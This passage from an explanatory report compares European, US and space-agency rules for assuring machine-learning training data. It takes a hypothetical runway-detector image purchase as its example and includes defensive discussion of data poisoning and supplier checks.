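EASA is basing the rules on Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from March 2024. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. It can still affect a project, because EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that records how a particular applicant must handle a certification issue.

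On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft of Issue 03, which remains a proposal, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds advanced automation (Level 3), in which the human user may be remote or absent, as well as symbolic AI and reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own actions, usually in a simulator. Developers may have no fixed dataset to hash, so a lineage record would have to cover the simulator and the reward function.

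### Learning assurance for 5,000 new images

Learning assurance takes up nearly 40 of Issue 02's 283 pages. Developers first set data quality requirements, adapted from those DO-200B uses for navigation databases. They then collect, label and prepare the data, divide it into separate sets, and verify at each stage that it meets the requirements.

Suppose the developers of the hypothetical runway detector want to fill the 23 empty cells among its 60 coverage cells. They buy 5,000 images from a new supplier that has filmed approaches in rain, in fog and at night.

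Developers have to state what data they need before they can judge what is delivered. A usable requirement might ask for at least 20 approaches at night in rain, with images in all five distance bands and corner labels accurate to two pixels, whereas "more night images" is too vague. EASA's objectives also call for requirements on the data's origin, its traceability through every processing step, its protection against corruption and the independence of the different sets.

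The supplier should identify the camera, flight, runway and time for each image. Developers also need to compare the new images with the old ones. If all the pictures of rain at night come from one camera, the model may learn to recognise that camera's noise instead of learning to handle rain. Buying some clear daytime images from the same camera would make this mistake less likely and easier to detect.

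If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen labels from a set of 5,000 and find no mistakes, about 1% of the set, or 50 labels, could still be wrong. Checking all 5,000 at 30 seconds each would take about 42 hours. If the supplier used a trained model to label the images, the full check may also remove the need to qualify that model, which means producing formal evidence that it is reliable enough. EASA says that AI-based tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs, a condition that a sample of 300 wouldn't meet.

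Developers have to define every operation that changes the training images, such as cropping or adjusting the brightness. If the supplier compresses the images before delivery, the lineage record should include the compression software and settings. The aircraft's computer also has to prepare camera images to match those used in training.

**Independence.** EASA's objectives call for three separate datasets: one for training, one for choosing between versions of the model (the validation set) and one for the final test. At 30 images per approach, the supplier's images come from about 167 approaches. The developers should assign whole approaches, and preferably whole runways, to one set. If they reserve 33 approaches for the final test and the detector succeeds on all of them, its failure rate in these conditions could still be as high as 9%. If they put all the new images in the training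 set, they would learn almost nothing from the test about whether the purchase helped.

**Completeness and representativeness.** EASA considers a dataset complete if it sufficiently covers the operational design domain, and representative if its main characteristics are distributed as they will be in service. These aims can conflict. Suppose the purchase includes 40 approaches in fog at night, which brings the dataset to 367 approaches. About 11% are then in fog at night, compared with 0.1% in service. If the detector succeeds on 80% of those approaches and 99% of the others, it scores 96.9% on this dataset but would average 99.0% in service. The developers should therefore report the result for each condition and use the frequencies expected in service only to calculate the average.

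**Information security.** Issue 02 asks applicants to identify and reduce security risks to the AI-based system and its datasets that could affect safety, and to verify that their measures work. Here, the developers could allowlist the supplier's key for images only and check every file against a signed manifest. They could also use IBM's method to test the supplier as a source, although this probably wouldn't reveal a backdoor.

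The label check is weak protection against poisoning. If 10 of the 5,000 images are poisoned, a random sample of 300 has a 46% chance of including at least one, and a reviewer may not recognise it. Evidence of the supplier's honesty therefore has to come mainly from its records, its access controls and comparisons with original camera files.

Retraining the detector with the added images changes its parameters, so the developers have to test it on the old conditions as well as the new ones. If the detector is already part of an approved aircraft, installing the new version is also a design change.

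### A delayed industry standard

EUROCAE, the European standards body behind ED-76B, is writing a more detailed standard with the US engineering organisation SAE International. EUROCAE will publish it as ED-324 and SAE as ARP6983.

*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a study of a chip design for machine learning, explains that the standard uses a W-shaped development process. The first V covers designing and validating the model, and the second covers implementing and verifying it on the hardware that will run it. The second V is needed because an aircraft's computer may store the parameters with fewer digits than the training computer did, which can change the model's outputs. The standard also relies on existing practice for software (DO-178C) and electronic hardware (DO-254).

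According to the study, EASA is expected to recognise ED-324 as a means of compliance. That is plausible because EASA takes part in the working group, but the standard isn't finished. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft from 1 August until mid-September 2025, and was then aiming to publish in June 2026 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The working group's page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

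The standard's title has also become more modest, changing from a "process standard" for products "implementing AI" in the 2025 draft to "considerations" for systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information, example uses and a separate analysis of reinforcement learning in June 2027, so early users may have to apply the standard without them.

The working group is also preparing a report on information security in the development of AI for aviation. This report and ED-324 are both drafts with the same target date. Until then, developers who need an aviation document on poisoning will have to rely on EASA's concept paper and general security advice.

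### Security rules that already apply

European aviation organisations already have binding information security duties under a set of rules called Part-IS. According to EASA, the rules began to apply on 16 October 2025 under one regulation, which covers aircraft designers, manufacturers and others. They have applied since 22 February 2026 under another, which covers airlines, maintenance organisations and others.

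Part-IS requires organisations to manage information security risks that could affect aviation safety. It applies to the organisation as a whole rather than to particular datasets. But if an intruder could make a runway detector unsafe by changing its training images, the manufacturer would struggle to justify leaving the image server out of its risk assessment. The terms of reference for EASA's AI rules list one of the two Part-IS regulations for amendment, so more specific duties may follow.

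General standards could provide some of the missing detail. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* describes a draft European standard on the security of AI systems. The draft covers measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, in almost the same words as Article 15 of the AI Act. It also covers model poisoning through pre-trained components, which matters for image models because developers often start with a network that someone else trained on millions of web pictures. The draft is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure is adequate, which the Act doesn't do.

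EN 304 223, a standard from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, sets basic security requirements for AI. It is based on a code of practice that the British government published in January 2025. The code requires developers who use public training data to document how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it. The record should include at least the source and the date and time of collection, so that developers can check later whether a reported poisoning attack affected their data. For a dataset such as LARD, this would mean recording the address of each online video and when it was downloaded.

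### The American approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) gives principles for introducing AI gradually, within existing approval processes and using industry standards. It doesn't list requirements for datasets. An American applicant still has to meet the general safety rules for aircraft systems, and agrees with the FAA on how to do so for each project.

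The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed once training ends, from learning AI, which continues to change in service. The runway detector is learned AI. Training on the 5,000 images produces a new version, which the developers can test before anyone installs it. A detector that learned from every landing would take in new data without that testing, so a poisoned image could affect the next approach.

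Xwing's proposal to rely mainly on a protected test set may suit the FAA's flexible approach, but it would leave an applicant with less evidence to offer if the FAA asked about backdoors. ARP6983 could reduce the difference between the US and European approaches, because its text is meant to match ED-324.

### Space agencies

Spacecraft have no equivalent of an aircraft type certificate. The customer, often a space agency, sets most of the technical requirements in the contract. In Europe, these requirements usually come from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), whose standards agencies and companies write together.

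ECSS published a machine learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, in November 2024. It covers how to develop and qualify models for space missions, including how to handle their data. The handbook contains only guidance, unlike an ECSS standard, whose requirements become binding when a contract refers to it. A customer who wants signed lineage records or separate test images should therefore write them into the contract. ESA's catalogue of AI security risks can help the customer decide which threats the contract should cover.

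NASA has binding software requirements, but they cover software in general. Its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, is more useful for rendered training images. Projects that follow it assess how credible a simulation is, partly by the pedigree of its inputs. Inputs traceable to measurements of the real system rate higher than informal estimates. In the earlier SPEED+ camera example, the calibrated focal length would rate higher than the nominal one, so the assessment might expose the mistake. NASA wrote the standard for simulations that support engineering decisions, so a project would have to choose to apply it to training data.

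### What each regime would ask about the 5,000 images

| Source | Status | Evidence for the new images |
|---|---|---|
| Part-IS | Binding in the EU | A risk assessment that covers the supplier, the transfer and the storage of the files |
| EASA's Issue 02 | Guidance, and the basis for proposed rules | Data requirements, origin, label checks, separate sets, coverage, security measures and new test results |
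| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | Records of the development process and tests on the aircraft's hardware |
| FAA | General safety rules and a non-binding roadmap | Evidence agreed for the project |
| British code behind EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Source, date and use of any images taken from public sources |
| ECSS handbook | Guidance | Whatever the contract requires |
| NASA-STD-7009 | A NASA standard, if a project applies it to rendered images | Pedigree of the simulator's inputs |

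Developers could satisfy most of these expectations with the same lineage record. An organisation that works in both Europe and the United States would do best to collect the evidence described in Issue 02 from the start, because an image's origin is hard to reconstruct years later.

### Cost, secrecy and vague tests

Small companies may find the work expensive. Checking the labels in the example takes about a week, but repeating the tests of the whole system could take much longer. EASA therefore wants the effort to be proportionate to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system. Issue 02 has a chapter on adjusting its objectives, with separate provisions for information security. A tool that suggests which aircraft to inspect next would need less evidence than a system that steers an aircraft towards the runway. This is sensible, but it helps small suppliers only if developers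 pass the lower requirements on to them.

Suppliers may also refuse to reveal how they collected or labelled their images, because competitors could copy their methods. EASA suggests that authorities ask what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment. An independent assessor could inspect the supplier's records under a confidentiality agreement and report only whether they meet the requirements. But the developers would still need some details themselves. If two networks are supposed to check each other, for example, the developers have to know whether both training sets contain images from the same source.

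The tests of completeness are harder to defend. EASA's definition requires a dataset to cover the operational design domain "sufficiently", but the developers' own requirements determine what that means, so a team could set a low target and meet it. EASA has supported a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval, on practical methods for measuring completeness, representativeness and robustness. Like the coverage table, these methods can't identify a condition that nobody listed.

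EASA also recommends that authorities ask applicants about their data sources, operating limits and planned evidence before discussing a detailed route to approval. For the runway detector, an inspector could then object that the plan leaves out a condition, such as snow on the runway, before the developers pay for 5,000 images without it.
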